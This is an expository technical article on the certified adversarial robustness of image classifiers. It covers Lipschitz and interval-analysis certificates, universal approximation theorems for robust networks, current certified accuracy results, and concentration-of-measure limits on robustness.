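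In networks trained the usual way, the regions are so small that the guarantees are nearly worthless. Croce and colleagues therefore add a penalty during training for every example that is too close to the edge of its region or to the decision boundary. This makes the regions around the data much larger. For some datasets, the method then finds the exact smallest perturbation for up to 99% of test inputs.

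Pushing only the decision boundary away from the inputs does not produce good guarantees. Many other methods of proof also work well only if most units stay either on or off throughout the neighbourhood of an input. Adversarial training, which trains a network on attacked inputs, does not ensure this. Croce and colleagues found that networks trained only in this way often had no useful guarantee, even though the form of adversarial training they used had withstood attacks in practice.

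## Universal approximators that are provably robust

Croce and colleagues proved that particular networks are robust at particular inputs. More generally, if the classes of a task lie some distance apart, some network is robust at every input in those classes. The argument for this relies on the universal approximation theorem, from which Yao draws the opposite conclusion.

### A robust network for separated classes

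Let A and B be the sets of all inputs in two classes, and suppose that every point of A is at least 2r away from every point of B. Write d(x, A) for the distance from x to the nearest point of A, and define

f(x) = ½·[d(x, B) − d(x, A)].

If we move x by a distance δ, its distance to any set changes by at most δ. The bracket therefore changes by at most 2δ and f by at most δ, so the Lipschitz constant of f is at most 1. At an input in A, the distance to A is zero and the distance to B is at least 2r, so f is at least r. At an input in B, f is at most −r. The sign of f therefore identifies the class of every input in A or B, and moving such an input by less than r cannot change that sign.

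This function is continuous, so some ReLU network N differs from it by less than η at every point of a bounded region that contains the data and their surroundings. If we move an input in A by δ, the network's output is greater than r − δ − η, which is positive if δ is at most r − η. The same holds for B with the signs reversed. With r = 0.1 and η = 0.01, the network classifies every input in A and B correctly and is robust up to a radius of 0.09.

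Sometimes no approximation is needed. If A is the interval from 0 to 0.4 and B the interval from 0.6 to 1, then on the unit interval

f(x) = 0.3 − 0.5x − 0.5·max(0, x − 0.4) + 0.5·max(0, x − 0.6),

which is already a small ReLU network. Its decision boundary is at 0.5, as far as possible from both classes.

The argument extends to any number of classes if the score for each class is minus the distance to that class. At an input of class y, the score for y is 0 and every other score is at most −2r. A perturbation of size δ lowers the score for y by at most δ and raises the others by at most δ, and the network's errors can narrow the gap by another 2η. The network's prediction is therefore again correct for any perturbation smaller than r − η.

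This refutes the claim that a universal approximator cannot be both useful and safe. Yang and colleagues had also proved that a classifier can be both accurate and robust when the classes are separated. The gaps they measured between classes in standard image collections were several times the usual perturbation radii. But A and B contain every input the task could produce, and nobody has a list of all of them. The proof does not show how to find the network from examples. It also gives no guarantee if the classes touch, because then r is zero.

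### Close everywhere or close on average

The proof needs a network that is close to f at every point, not just on average. Suppose a classifier on the unit interval is right everywhere except on 1,000 evenly spaced spikes, each 0.000001 wide. The spikes cover 0.1% of the interval, so the classifier is 99.9% accurate on uniformly random inputs. Yet every point is within about 0.0005 of a spike, so the failures are ε-dense at that radius.

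A continuous network can have spikes like these only if it is very steep. It needs a slope of 200,000 to fall from a score of 0.1 to zero within half the width of a spike. A network that stays within 0.01 of f at every point cannot have these spikes, because it cannot reach zero where f is 0.1.

Test accuracy measures only closeness on average.

A network that stays within 0.01 of f at every point can still have ripples almost 0.01 high and as steep as we like. These ripples don't change the answer near the data, so the network is robust, but its Lipschitz constant may be too large to use in proving this.

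### The boundary that every classifier has

If the inputs form a connected space, no classifier that gives more than one answer can be robust at every input. Suppose every input had a small ball around it on which the answer stayed the same. Then the sets of inputs receiving each answer would divide the space into disjoint open sets, which is impossible for a connected space. For example, we can gradually blend a photograph of a cat into one of a dog. If the classifier gets both right, its answer must change somewhere along the way, and the images just before and after the change are not robust.

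This limit applies equally to a linear classifier with two answers, so it does not come from expressive power. It also does not make failures dense. In the example with two intervals, the numbers between 0.4 and 0.6 are less than 0.1 from the decision boundary, but none of them belongs to either class, so no input of the task is fragile at any radius below 0.1. If the two classes met at 0.5, inputs next to that point would be fragile even for a perfect classifier.

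A classifier can also decline to answer near its boundary. Brau and colleagues describe GloRo, a method that adds an extra class meaning "no answer". The classifier chooses this class whenever the margin is too small to guarantee robustness at a chosen radius. The remaining boundary lies between answering and abstaining, so a perturbation within the radius can change "cat" to "no answer" but never to "dog".

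### Networks that a simple program can check

A robust network is more useful if someone can prove that it is robust. Interval analysis, one of the simplest methods, replaces each input number with the range of values that the perturbation allows, then works out a range for every unit, layer by layer. The final range always contains every output the network can produce from those inputs, but it may be much too wide, because the method ignores that different units depend on the same input. For x between 0 and 1, interval analysis gives x − x a range from −1 to 1, although x − x is always 0.

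The way a network is written can decide whether the method succeeds. Take the tent function from the first section,

h(x) = max(0, x) − 2·max(0, x − 1) + max(0, x − 2),

with the answer "inside" whenever h exceeds 1/2. For inputs between 0.8 and 1.2, the first term lies between 0.8 and 1.2, the second between −0.4 and 0, and the third is 0. Interval analysis therefore gives a range from 0.4 to 1.2, which includes values below 1/2 and proves nothing. But the same function is also

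h(x) = max(0, 1 − max(0, x − 1) − max(0, 1 − x)).

Here each inner term lies between 0 and 0.2, so the output lies between 0.6 and 1, and the answer is provably "inside". The ordinary universal approximation theorem guarantees a network that computes nearly the right function, but that network may be written in a form for which interval analysis gives bounds too loose to prove the answer.

*Universal Approximation with Certified Networks* (Baader, Mirman and Vechev, 2019) proved a stronger theorem that closes this gap. For any continuous function f on a closed and bounded region and any tolerance δ > 0, there is a ReLU network such that, on every box in the region, the range that interval analysis gives for the network matches the true range of f to within δ at both ends.

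A box with equal sides is a ball in the ℓ∞ norm, so this theorem applies to the function f for two separated classes if we measure distances in that norm. If r = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, interval analysis proves that the resulting network is robust at every input in A and B for any radius below 0.09.

The proof cuts f into horizontal slices of height at most δ/2 and builds a small network for each slice. Each network is a sum of "bumps", functions that equal 1 on one box of a fine grid and fall to 0 before the next grid points, with the sum capped at 1. Interval analysis always keeps a slice's output between 0 and 1, so the error from any slice is at most the slice's height. For a given input box, most slices are clearly full or clearly empty, and the analysis computes these exactly. Only two slices near each end of f's range on the box can contribute error, so the error at each end is at most δ.

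Wang, Albarghouthi and colleagues (2020), in *Interval Universal Approximation for Neural Networks*, extended the theorem to almost every activation function in use. They require only that copies of the function can be combined into one that never decreases and levels off at both ends. For ReLU, one such combination is max(0, 1 − max(0, −x)), which rises from 0 to 1 and stays there. Multiplying its input by a large number turns it into nearly a sudden step, and the difference between two shifted steps is close to 1 on an interval and close to 0 elsewhere. More step functions combine these intervals into boxes, which replace the bumps. So if a classification task has a robust solution, there is also a neural network that solves it robustly, and interval analysis can prove that the network is robust.

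Both constructions are far too large to use for images. In the example with δ = 0.01, the grid needs 200 steps along each input, which gives more than 10 to the power 7,000 cells for a small colour image with 3,072 numbers. A better construction might be far smaller, but Wang and colleagues also proved that no efficient method can produce such a construction for every network.

Their proof is about finding the lowest and highest outputs of a network whose inputs and outputs lie between 0 and 1. An error of 1/2 is trivial to achieve, because we can always answer 1/2. For any smaller error, they showed that the problem is strictly harder than the NP-complete problems, assuming that coNP is not contained in NP. (NP-complete problems are the hardest of those whose solutions are easy to check. The assumption is that some true statements have no short proof, even though a counterexample would quickly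 refute them if they were false.) If we could efficiently convert any network into one suited to interval analysis, we could solve this problem efficiently by converting the network and reading off its range.

So even someone who has a robust network may be unable to convert it efficiently into a provably robust one. But this is a worst-case result about arbitrary networks, and it does not rule out training a network that is easy to check from the start.

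### Networks with a limit on their slope

Another way to get provable robustness is to build networks whose output cannot change by more than their input does. If every layer has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, so does the whole network. Such a 1-Lipschitz network cannot approximate steeper functions, such as x² for large x. But the function f for separated classes has a Lipschitz constant of 1, so it is enough for these networks to be able to approximate every 1-Lipschitz function.

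Ordinary ReLU layers fail this test, even for the absolute value of a single number. We can write |x| as max(0, x) + max(0, −x), with weights of 1 and −1 in the first layer and 1 and 1 in the second. Each of these weight matrices can stretch a vector by a factor of √2, so both must be divided by √2, and the network then computes only |x|/2. Anil, Lucas and Grosse (2018) proved in *Sorting Out Lipschitz Function Approximation* that if a network's weight matrices never stretch a vector and its slope is 1 or −1 almost everywhere, the network must be linear, so no choice of weights can produce |x|. This holds for any activation function that acts on each number separately, never decreases and is itself 1-Lipschitz.

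Their remedy is GroupSort, an activation function that divides a layer's values into groups and sorts each group. Sorting only rearranges numbers, so it doesn't reduce the slope. To compute |x|, the first layer produces x/√2 and −x/√2, and sorting puts |x|/√2 first and −|x|/√2 second. The last layer subtracts the second from the first and divides by √2, which gives |x|. Neither layer's weight matrix increases the distance between any two of its inputs.

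Anil and colleagues then proved that GroupSort networks with suitably limited weights can approximate every 1-Lipschitz function with one output, when distances are measured in the ℓ∞ norm. Their proof adapts a classical result, the Stone–Weierstrass theorem. It requires two properties of a family of 1-Lipschitz functions:

- The maximum and the minimum of any two members are also in the family.
- For any two inputs, some member takes any pair of values there that a 1-Lipschitz function could take.

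For each pair of inputs, we can choose a member that matches the target function at both. We then fix one input and vary the other. By continuity, each chosen member stays above the target minus a small tolerance in some neighbourhood of the second input, and finitely many of these neighbourhoods cover the region. The maximum of the corresponding members is therefore never below the target by more than the tolerance, and it still matches the target at the fixed input. By taking the minimum of finitely many such maxima, for different fixed inputs, we get a function that is also never above the target by more than the tolerance. Maxima and minima of 1-Lipschitz functions are 1-Lipschitz, so this function still obeys the limit on the slope.

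Murari, Furuya and Schönlieb (2025), in *Approximation theory for 1-Lipschitz ResNets*, proved the corresponding result for the ℓ2 norm, and with ReLU units. A ResNet, or residual network, adds a correction to a layer's input instead of replacing it. Their layers compute

x − τ·Wᵀ·max(0, Wx + b),

where W stretches no vector and τ is between 0 and 2. Every such layer is 1-Lipschitz. With a single input, W = −1, b = 0 and τ = 2, it computes x + 2·max(0, −x), which is exactly |x|. With two inputs, a similar choice sorts them. Murari's group first let both the width and the depth of the network grow, then showed that a fixed width is enough if limited linear maps are placed between the residual layers.

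For two separated classes, this theorem gives a network that is both robust and easy to check. Its output is within 0.01 of f, so it is at least 0.09 away from zero at every input in A and B. Because the network's slope is at most 1, its answer cannot change within 0.09 of any of these inputs, and the output alone is enough to verify this.

The theorem covers functions with one output, whereas most classifiers have a score for each class. Brau and colleagues describe the case of several outputs as unknown, although Murari and colleagues state an extension to it. A simple solution is to use a separate network for each output. *Deep backward multistep high-order regression methods* (2026), a paper on solving differential equations, does this with GroupSort networks. The Lipschitz constant of the combined output can then rise by a factor of up to the square root of the number of outputs, or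 about 3.2 for ten classes. This need not reduce a classifier's guaranteed radius, because the predicted class depends only on the gaps between scores, and each gap changes by at most twice the distance the input moves. If each score approximates minus the distance to its class, the gap between the correct score and any other is at least 2r − 2η before the input moves, so the guaranteed radius is still r − η.

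These theorems give no useful limit on network size either. The ordinary theorem needs only one hidden layer, but *Universal Lipschitz Approximation in Bounded Depth Neural Networks* (2019) points out that the proof for GroupSort uses as many layers as necessary. The choice of activation function also matters in practice. *1-Lipschitz Neural Networks are more expressive with N-Activations* (2023) reports that one common type of 1-Lipschitz layer could not fit a simple N-shaped function when the activation was ReLU, absolute value or sorting in pairs, but could with an N-shaped one.

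### Certificates and the claim that nobody can verify safety

A certificate is a radius around an input within which the classifier's answer provably cannot change. The certificate in the first section, the margin divided by √2·L, follows from the Lipschitz constant L. The gap between the scores of classes y and j is the dot product of the score vector with a vector of length √2 that has 1 in position y, −1 in position j and 0 elsewhere. If the input moves by δ, the score vector moves by at most L·δ, so the gap changes by at most √2·L·δ. A classifier with two classes can use the sign of a single score, and then the radius is the absolute value of the score divided by L.

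A large margin does not guarantee robustness unless the network's Lipschitz constant is small. Brau and colleagues compared two networks on the same CIFAR-10 photograph. An ordinary ResNet-56 had a margin of 10.2, but a perturbation of about 0.07 in the ℓ2 norm changed its classification. A 1-Lipschitz network had a margin of only 0.34, yet its classification was certified against any perturbation smaller than about 0.24.

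Yao denies that guarantees like this are possible. As corollaries of the main theorem, Yao concludes that any system able to detect catastrophes in universal approximators must have dense catastrophes itself, and that no universal approximator can give mathematical guarantees about the safety of others. In the nearly identical proofs, the detector or verifier has to handle arbitrarily complex functions, so it must be a universal approximator, and is therefore unsafe and unreliable by the main theorem.

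The first step of this argument is false. To compute a Lipschitz certificate, a program subtracts one score from another and divides by a known number. Interval analysis needs only addition, multiplication and comparison. Neither method has to approximate arbitrary functions to give correct guarantees about a network that can. A verifier can also answer "unknown", so it can be simple without ever giving a false guarantee.

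Exact verification is also possible, at least in principle. A ReLU network with N units has at most 2ᴺ linear regions, and checking each one with linear programming determines whether any input within the radius changes the answer. The search for failures or proofs can even be done by an unreliable neural network, because a simple program can check what it finds. Confirming a failure takes only one run of the network being verified.

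A certificate guarantees only that the network's prediction is stable. Brau and colleagues explain that a method would need the true answer when the network is used to guarantee correctness as well, and that no current method has it. On a labelled test set, we can check both stability and correctness. Certified accuracy is the share of images that the network classifies correctly and for which the certificate covers the whole perturbation radius.

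### Where verification becomes difficult

Exact verification can take far too long. Brau and colleagues cite a proof by Katz and colleagues that the problem is NP-complete for ReLU networks. Wang and colleagues note that, strictly speaking, this result concerns finding a violation, not proving that there is none.

The difficulty arises because networks can compute logical formulas. Let X and Y be 0 or 1, and let a unit output 1 when its input is positive and 0 otherwise. The unit computes "X and Y" when its input is X + Y − 1.5, and "X or Y" when its input is X + Y − 0.5. "Not X" is 1 − X. We can build any logical formula from these parts, so deciding whether some input makes the network output 1 is the same as deciding whether the formula can be true. ReLU units can approximate this step function closely enough for the same argument to work.

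This is again a worst-case statement, and a network designed for verification can avoid the worst case. The drawback is that a quick method may give a radius much smaller than the true one. *Lipschitz-Margin Training* (2018), an early paper on training with these certificates, estimated that even with an exact Lipschitz constant for the neighbourhood of each input, the perturbations an attack needed would still be at least 1.8 times as large as the guaranteed radius.

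Lipschitz certificates also do not work directly for transformers, because their attention layers have no finite Lipschitz constant. An attention layer computes weighted averages of its inputs, and the weights depend on products of those same inputs. Take the simplest case, with two single numbers x₁ and x₂ and all the layer's own parameters equal to 1. The first output is

x₂ + w·(x₁ − x₂), where w = 1/(1 + e^(−x₁(x₁ − x₂))).

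At x₁ = 0 and x₂ = −c, the slope with respect to x₁ is 1/2 + c²/4. That is 25.5 for c = 10 and about 2,500 for c = 100, so no single number bounds the slope for all inputs. On a bounded set of inputs the slope is bounded, but the bound may be very large. Researchers have designed attention layers with a finite Lipschitz constant, but Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified as robust at radii comparable to those for convolutional networks, the older type of image classifier.

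Randomized smoothing avoids the problem, since it works for any classifier. It adds random Gaussian noise to the input many times, runs the classifier on each noisy copy and returns the most common answer. Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise, and p₁ and p₂ the probabilities of the two most common answers. The smoothed answer cannot change within an ℓ2 radius of

(σ/2)·[Ψ⁻¹(p₁) − Ψ⁻¹(p₂)],

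where Ψ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. With σ = 0.5 and probabilities of 90% and 10%, the radius is about 0.64.

Smoothing even repairs Tanay and Griffin's classifier, which mislabels every rational number. A number with Gaussian noise added is irrational with probability 1, so the smoothed classifier gives the right sign for every number except 0. But each answer usually takes thousands of runs of the original classifier, and the guarantee holds only with high probability because the program has to estimate p₁ and p₂ from a sample.

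Certificates can also fail because of software errors. The theorems hold for exact arithmetic on real numbers, but computers round their results. Brau and colleagues report that Tobler and colleagues found exploitable flaws in the standard implementation of GloRo. In one demonstration, the program certified a model as robust on 98.42% of the MNIST test digits at an ℓ2 radius of 1.58, but attacks within that radius succeeded more often than that percentage allows.

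A common way of estimating a layer's Lipschitz constant has a similar weakness. It approaches the true value from below, so stopping early gives too small a constant and too large a radius. Another method avoids this by approaching from above. Tobler's group also wrote a certifier and used proof-checking software to prove that it works correctly. Careful engineering can therefore fix faulty certifiers, so they are not evidence that verification is impossible.

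### Certified accuracy today

The best deterministic certificates for the ℓ2 norm now come from networks that keep every layer's Lipschitz constant at 1. Most of them use orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect a vector without changing its length. The product of the layers' constants is then 1, compared with about 790,000 for AlexNet.

*Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2025) presents BRONet, which uses matrices of the form I − 2V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ. Such a matrix reverses every direction in the span of V's columns and leaves perpendicular directions unchanged, so it is orthogonal for any V with independent columns. Training can therefore adjust V freely without breaking the guarantee. The loss function also stops encouraging larger margins on images whose margins are already large, so that training can improve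 the others.

LipNeXt, by Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), updates its orthogonal matrices directly. It uses small approximations to speed up each step, then replaces each matrix with the nearest exactly orthogonal one after every pass through the data. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson also proved that a convolution on a single channel, with the image's edges wrapped around, preserves all distances only if it just shifts the image and perhaps reverses its sign. LipNeXt therefore replaces ordinary convolutions, which combine neighbouring pixels, with shifts, and uses the orthogonal matrices for mixing.

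The table gives the percentage of test images that each network classifies correctly without perturbation, and the percentage it classifies correctly with a certificate at each of three ℓ2 radii. CIFAR-100 resembles CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes.

| Dataset | Network | Unaltered | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | LipNeXt | 92.7 | 81.7 | 68.6 | 55.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | BRONet | 87.2 | 78.3 | 67.4 | 54.5 |
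| CIFAR-100 | LipNeXt | 63.6 | 55.2 | 39.2 | 28.3 |
| CIFAR-100 | BRONet | 61.6 | 49.1 | 37.7 | 27.2 |
| ImageNet | LipNeXt | 57.0 | 41.2 | – | – |
| ImageNet | BRONet | 52.3 | 40.7 | 30.3 | 21.6 |

All of these networks except LipNeXt on ImageNet were also trained on images from a generative model. A separate LipNeXt network, trained on ImageNet for a radius of 1, reached 22.4% certified accuracy, but its accuracy on unaltered images fell to 41.0%.

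For more than four fifths of the CIFAR-10 test images, then, a network with half a billion parameters gives a correct answer that provably no perturbation of length 36/255 changes. At that radius, its failures are not ε-dense around real data. However, the radius is small, about 0.14. Changing every number in a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 moves the image by about 1.7, twelve times as far. Certificates for the ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 have been much weaker. In 2019, Baader and colleagues reported that the best result for CIFAR-10 was a certified accuracy of 32%, from a network that classified only 49% of unaltered images correctly.

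Enlarging a network can raise its certified accuracy. On 400 of the ImageNet classes, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson made a 32-layer network four times as wide. Its accuracy on unaltered images rose from 40.5% to 51.7%, and its certified accuracy at a radius of 1 rose from 22.9% to 30.0%. Adding layers beyond 32 helped much less. On CIFAR-10, enlarging the network further without extra data lowered certified accuracy, which they attribute to overfitting.

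Training on more data raises certified accuracy. Prach and Lampert (2024), in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, trained 1-Lipschitz networks on portions of CIFAR-10 while keeping total computation the same. Each doubling of the training set raised certified accuracy at 36/255 by about five percentage points. Artificial images bring a smaller gain per doubling. Lai and colleagues added four million of them to the usual 50,000 training images, an increase of more than six doublings, and BRONet's certified accuracy rose from 70.6% to 78.3%.

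Researchers disagree about what holds these networks back. Hu, Leino and colleagues (2023), in *A Recipe for Improved Certifiable Robustness*, found that the best ones tended to underfit their training data, and raised certified accuracy by up to 8.5 percentage points by adding both capacity and generated images. Prach and Lampert found that small 1-Lipschitz networks could fit the CIFAR-10 training set robustly if they trained for long enough, which took 3,000 passes through the data. One simple network reached almost perfect certified accuracy on the training images at a radius of 1, but did much worse on new images.

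## The argument from high-dimensional geometry

The robust networks constructed in the last section require classes that lie some distance apart. Several theorems from 2018 suggest that such separation is hard to achieve in high-dimensional spaces. They concern the input space rather than networks, so they cover every classifier, from a linear rule to a universal approximator. If they apply to real images, expressive power is not the cause of adversarial examples, and using less expressive classifiers would not remove them.

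### Nearly everything is close to any large set

The squared coordinates of a random point on the surface of a ball of radius 1 in n dimensions add up to 1, so a typical coordinate is only about 1/√n in size. For n = 3,072, the number of values in a small colour image, that is 0.018. If we treat one coordinate as height, nearly all of the surface therefore lies close to the equator. The share of the sphere that is more than 0.1 away from the southern half falls from 45% in three dimensions to less than one part in seven million in 3,072 dimensions.

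This is an example of concentration of measure, which means that in many high-dimensional spaces, almost all probability lies close to any set of substantial probability. An inequality that goes back to Paul Lévy shows that if we take any set covering at least half the sphere and add every point within a given distance, the result is at least as large as if we had started with a half-sphere, because an irregular set has more border and so grows faster.

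Something similar happens in the cube formed by images with values between 0 and 1. If an image is picked uniformly at random and its average brightness is above 1/2, the average typically exceeds 1/2 by about 1/√(12n). Lowering all n values by that amount brings the average to 1/2. This change has an ℓ2 length of 1/√12, or about 0.29, regardless of n, although the diagonal of the cube has length √n.

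Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are Adversarial Examples Inevitable?*, proved a general version for the cube. They start with n independent numbers from the standard normal distribution. Mathematicians already knew that half-spaces grow least under this distribution, among sets of equal probability. Replacing each number with the probability of drawing a smaller one gives a uniformly random point in the cube. This shrinks all distances by a factor of at least √(2π), or about 2.5, so sets in the cube grow at least that much faster. If a set fills at least half the cube, the share of the cube farther than ε from it is at most exp(−πε²)/(2πε). For ε = 1, this bound is 0.7%.

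### A limit that holds for every classifier

Suppose a classifier assigns a class to less than half of the cube. Everything it labels differently then fills more than half, so at most exp(−πε²)/(2πε) of the cube is farther than ε from a different answer. Only inputs in that small remainder can be both correctly classified and safe. Let U be the highest density of the class, relative to an even spread over the whole cube. The remainder can contain at most U times its volume in probability. A random input from the class is therefore misclassified, or has an adversarial example within ε, with probability at least

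1 − U·exp(−πε²)/(2πε).

(The published theorem has 2π in the exponent. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues give the corrected form, which follows from the proof.)

With U = 1 and ε = 1, the probability is 99.3%. A perturbation of length 1, spread evenly over 3,072 values, changes each by about 4.6/255. If two classes each fill half the cube evenly, U is 2 and the probability is still 98.6%. Shafahi and colleagues also cover attacks that change only a few values, by any amount. With U = 2, the corresponding probability is 99.7% for attacks that change 150 of the 3,072 values.

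The theorem applies even to a perfect classifier, because Shafahi and colleagues use the corrupted-instance definition, under which an altered input can count as adversarial even if the classifier labels it correctly. When two classes fill the two halves of the cube, nearly every input lies close to the border, so a small change can move it into the other class. Here the theorem shows that classes this spread out cannot be far apart, but it does not show that the classifier makes mistakes.

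The choice of norm matters too. Suppose images are spread evenly over the unit cube, the true class depends only on whether an image's first value exceeds 1/2, and a classifier uses the same rule. In the ℓ2 norm, a change of length slightly over 1/2 can flip the answer for any image. But at the usual ℓ∞ radius of 8/255, an attacker can flip it only if the first value is within 8/255 of 1/2, as it is for 6% of images. So even for evenly spread data, there is no general theorem that adversarial examples are inevitable at that radius. Shafahi and colleagues note that their guarantee is weak on the cube in the ℓ∞ norm for this reason, but much stronger on the sphere.

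### How spread out a class has to be

At ε = 1, the bound falls to zero once U exceeds about 145. In 3,072 dimensions, even a slight restriction on the images can push the density far past that. For example, if a class is spread evenly over all images that never use the top 1/255 of the brightness range, U is about 175,000. Each value loses only 0.4% of its range, but each loss raises the density by about 0.4%, and these increases compound across all 3,072 values.

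For this class, the guarantee becomes positive again if we allow slightly larger perturbations, with ε of about 1.8, or eight brightness steps per value. If every value uses only 90% of the range, ε must be about 10, or 46 steps per value. If every value uses half the range, ε must be 26, or 120 steps, which is enough to turn almost any picture into another. The theorem is therefore informative only for classes that nearly fill the cube, and images from such classes would look like random noise.

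Real images are far from that, because neighbouring pixels usually have similar values. Shafahi and colleagues studied the effect of this in large images with a thought experiment called "big MNIST", in which each pixel of a handwritten digit becomes a b by b block of identical pixels. They proved that every classifier of the small digits is vulnerable to perturbations of length ε for some share of the images if and only if every classifier of the large digits is vulnerable to perturbations of length bε for the same share. The large images, as vectors, are also b times as long, so the limit stays the same relative to the image. The dimension rises by a factor of b², but U rises fast enough to cancel the effect.

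Ordinarily trained networks nevertheless became easier to fool as the digit images got larger. With adversarial training, the perturbations needed to fool the networks roughly doubled each time the image width doubled, as the theorem predicts for the limit. Shafahi and colleagues attribute the ordinary networks' fragility to training. They also compared digits enlarged to 3,136 values with CIFAR-10 photographs, which have 3,072. Networks for the photographs were much easier to fool, with or without adversarial training. Since the dimensions are almost equal, they attribute the difference largely to the complexity of the images. They call the question of whether adversarial examples are inevitable "ill-posed" because the answer depends on the data, the attacker and the norm.

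### Images from a smooth generator

If real images lie on a thin surface inside the cube, U is infinite and the theorem for the cube doesn't apply directly. *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier* (Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi, 2018) doesn't use densities on the cube. It assumes that a smooth function g turns d random numbers from the standard normal distribution into an image, as many image generators do. Smooth here means that a small change in the numbers makes only a small change in the image.

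A classifier of images then also divides up the space of random numbers, where concentration applies. Suppose g has Lipschitz constant L and no class has a probability above 1/2. The share of images whose answer changes within distance η is at least

1 − √(π/2)·exp(−η²/(2L²)).

For η = 2L, that is 83%. If we scale the images to have the same average length as the random inputs, that length is about √d. With L = 1, the perturbation is then 20% of the image's length for d = 100, but only 2% for d = 10,000. The generator could also have produced the altered images, so they need not look unnatural.

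Fawzi and colleagues count any small perturbation that changes the prediction, regardless of the true label, so their bound also applies to a perfect classifier or a person sorting the pictures. They conclude that if small perturbations do not fool people, a smooth generator with many random inputs cannot be an accurate model of natural images. A generator with few inputs, or one that jumps between classes, would be compatible with human robustness.

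Their theorem could also explain why one perturbation often fools several networks. If two classifiers rarely disagree, most images have a small perturbation that changes both predictions.

### Rare errors that are close to everything

Another group of theorems starts from the mistakes a classifier already makes. In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) studied an artificial task in which the right answer is always known. Each input is a random point on one of two concentric spheres in 500-dimensional space, with radii 1 and 1.3, and the classifier has to identify which sphere the point is on.

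They trained a ReLU network with two hidden layers on 50 million points, and it made no errors on 20 million new ones. But when they searched along the inner sphere from random starting points, they found errors an average distance of 0.18 away. The closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart. The search never left the sphere, so the true label could not change, and every error it found was an error under the error-region definition. In fewer than 100 dimensions, the same search found no errors.

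Gilmer and colleagues proved that something like this must happen whenever a classifier makes errors. For a given error rate, the errors are farthest from a typical point when they form a cap around one pole. In high dimensions, even a small cap reaches almost to the equator, and most of the sphere's surface lies near the equator. For an error rate of μ, the average distance to the nearest error is at most about Ψ⁻¹(1 − μ)/√n, where Ψ⁻¹ again converts a probability into standard deviations. With 500 dimensions and an error rate of 1%, that is about 0.10. To double the distance, the classifier would have to reduce its error rate to about one in 600,000.

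The researchers then trained 60 networks across three architectures, using different amounts of data. Whenever they could measure a network's error rate, its errors were about as far away as the theorem allows. A ReLU network with eight layers and 29 million parameters showed nearly the same relationship between error rate and distance as a much simpler network built from squares. On this task, extra expressive power did not make a network more fragile at a given error rate.

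The simpler network also shows how to escape the limit. After rotating the input, it computes a weighted sum of the squared coordinates and compares it with 1. It classifies every point on the spheres correctly if all 500 weights lie between 1/1.3², or about 0.59, and 1. With unlimited training data, all the weights did, so the network had no adversarial examples on the spheres. With a million training examples, most of the weights were outside this range, yet the network made no errors on 20 million random points. The effects of the incorrect weights average out for a random point, but an attacker can find errors by moving along the coordinates whose weights are furthest outside the range.

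The theorem thus shows that even a tiny error rate implies errors close to correctly classified points, but it does not show that the error rate must be above zero. A rule that classifies points by whether their distance from the centre is above or below 1.15 makes no errors, and no perturbation shorter than 0.15 changes its answer on either sphere.

Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody (2018), in *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning*, extended the argument to every space in which measure concentrates. Let α(b) be the largest share of probability that can lie farther than b from a set of probability at least 1/2. If a classifier's error rate is greater than α(b₁), then more than half of all inputs lie within b₁ of an error. Suppose instead that at least half of all inputs lie farther than b₁ from every error. By the definition of α, at most α(b₁) of the probability lies farther than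 b₁ from these inputs. The errors have more probability than that, so at least one error lies within b₁ of one of these inputs, which is a contradiction.

Since more than half of the inputs are now close to an error, we can apply concentration again to show that all but α(b₂) of the probability lies within b₁ + b₂ of an error. For data spread evenly over the cube, α(b) is at most exp(−πb²). If the error rate is just above 1%, then 99% of inputs are within about 2.4 of an error, or 11 brightness steps per value for a small colour image. If the error rate is one in a million, that distance rises only to 3.3, or 15 steps. Mahloujifar and colleagues show that the same reasoning covers spheres, normal distributions and any data whose components are independent, but they leave open whether it covers images.

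*Limitations of Adversarial Robustness* (Dohmatob, 2018) assumes that the inputs of each class, taken separately, satisfy an inequality from optimal transport theory. The inequality limits how far one has to move probability to turn the class's distribution into another. Normal distributions satisfy it, with a noise level σ equal to their standard deviation. If a classifier misclassifies a share e of a class, its robust accuracy on that class starts to collapse at a perturbation of length σ√(2·ln(1/e)), where ln is the natural logarithm.

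With an error rate of 1%, that length is about 3σ, and robust accuracy against perturbations of up to 6σ is at most 1%. Both distances are small compared with the noise in the data. If each of 3,072 values varies independently with standard deviation σ, a typical input is about 55σ from the class average.

These theorems use different definitions and assumptions, so they support different conclusions:

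| Theorem | Assumption about the inputs | Classifiers covered | Definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shafahi and colleagues | Each class has limited density on the sphere or cube | All, including perfect ones | Corrupted instance |
| Fawzi and colleagues | A smooth function produces them from normally distributed numbers | All, including perfect ones | Change of prediction |
| Gilmer and colleagues | Two concentric spheres | Those with some errors | Error region |
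| Mahloujifar and colleagues | Any concentrated distribution | Those with some errors | Error region |
| Dohmatob | Each class satisfies the transport inequality | Those with some errors on the class | Corrupted instance |

None of the assumptions mentions how many functions a model could represent. All of them concern the distribution of the data.

### Localized data

In *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023) reply that such results can be too general to apply to natural data. They point out that people recognise images quite robustly, and ask what properties a data distribution must have for a robust classifier to exist.

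Their central condition is that almost all of a class's probability lies in a set whose volume is at most a constant times exp(−an), for some rate a > 0. Pal and colleagues call such data "concentrated". Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues call them "localized", because concentration of measure is nearly the opposite idea. A robust classifier can exist only if at least one class is localized, at a rate that depends on the perturbation radius.

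The theorem for the cube shows why. If a class occupies less than half of the cube, the inputs from it that a classifier gets right and that are safe within ε have a total volume of at most exp(−πε²)/(2πε). If we allow the same average change per value in images of every size, ε² grows in proportion to n, and this bound shrinks exponentially with n. The classifier can then be robust on most of the class only if most of the class fits inside that shrinking volume.

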